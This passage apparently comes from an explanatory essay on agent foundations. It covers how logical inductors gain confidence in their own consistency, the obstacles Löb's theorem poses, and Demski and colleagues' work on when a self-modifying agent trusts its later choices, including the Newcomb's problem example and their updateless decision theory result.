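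A logical inductor can gain some confidence in its own consistency. Critch states in the slides *Logical Induction* that, as n grows day by day, the inductor becomes ever more certain that its axioms yield no contradiction in any proof of up to n symbols. The limit on proof length can also grow far faster than n. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the inductor never gets a proof that no contradiction will ever turn up.

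These guarantees describe long-run behavior, and convergence is slow. They don't establish how far a logical inductor should trust itself about a single choice. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* also leaves open whether logical inductors have sensible beliefs about logical impossibilities. An agent needs such beliefs when it considers an act it can prove it won't perform. Demski's learning agent, which eventually stops crossing the bridge, is built on a logical inductor. It still accepts the Löbian proof about its act, though its beliefs about its future beliefs may be reasonable.

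### Trusting a decision without knowing it

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version when given the chance. They want to know whether AI systems that can rewrite themselves would keep their safety properties. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that follows causal decision theory and can alter itself before the prediction would rather become a one-boxer, so by their standard it doesn't trust its later self to choose.

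Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle to earlier results of this kind, which concerned agents that had to prove their later choices would be good. Demski and colleagues instead study agents that maximize expected utility, following Stuart Armstrong's observation in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. (It still applies to whatever such an agent can prove, which is why the troll can stop a probabilistic agent too.)

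In Demski and colleagues' most interesting result, the agent is certain that it will perform whichever act its decision rule ranks highest, but it need not know which act that is. It can trust its later choice because of how it will make that choice, just as a patient can trust a good doctor without knowing what she will prescribe. This trust doesn't require the agent to have a conclusion D about its act, so it avoids the self-defeating proofs that affect Slepnev's agents. Demski and colleagues show that, given certain further assumptions, an agent using a form of updateless decision theory never strictly prefers to modify itself.

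The further assumptions are demanding. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one situation. The agent must expect its separate choices to fit together, and it must rate its later choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew what that choice was. Demski and colleagues compare this last requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They describe their results as mathematical sketches and think a realistic version would have to explain how an agent with limited computing power can reason about its own expectations.
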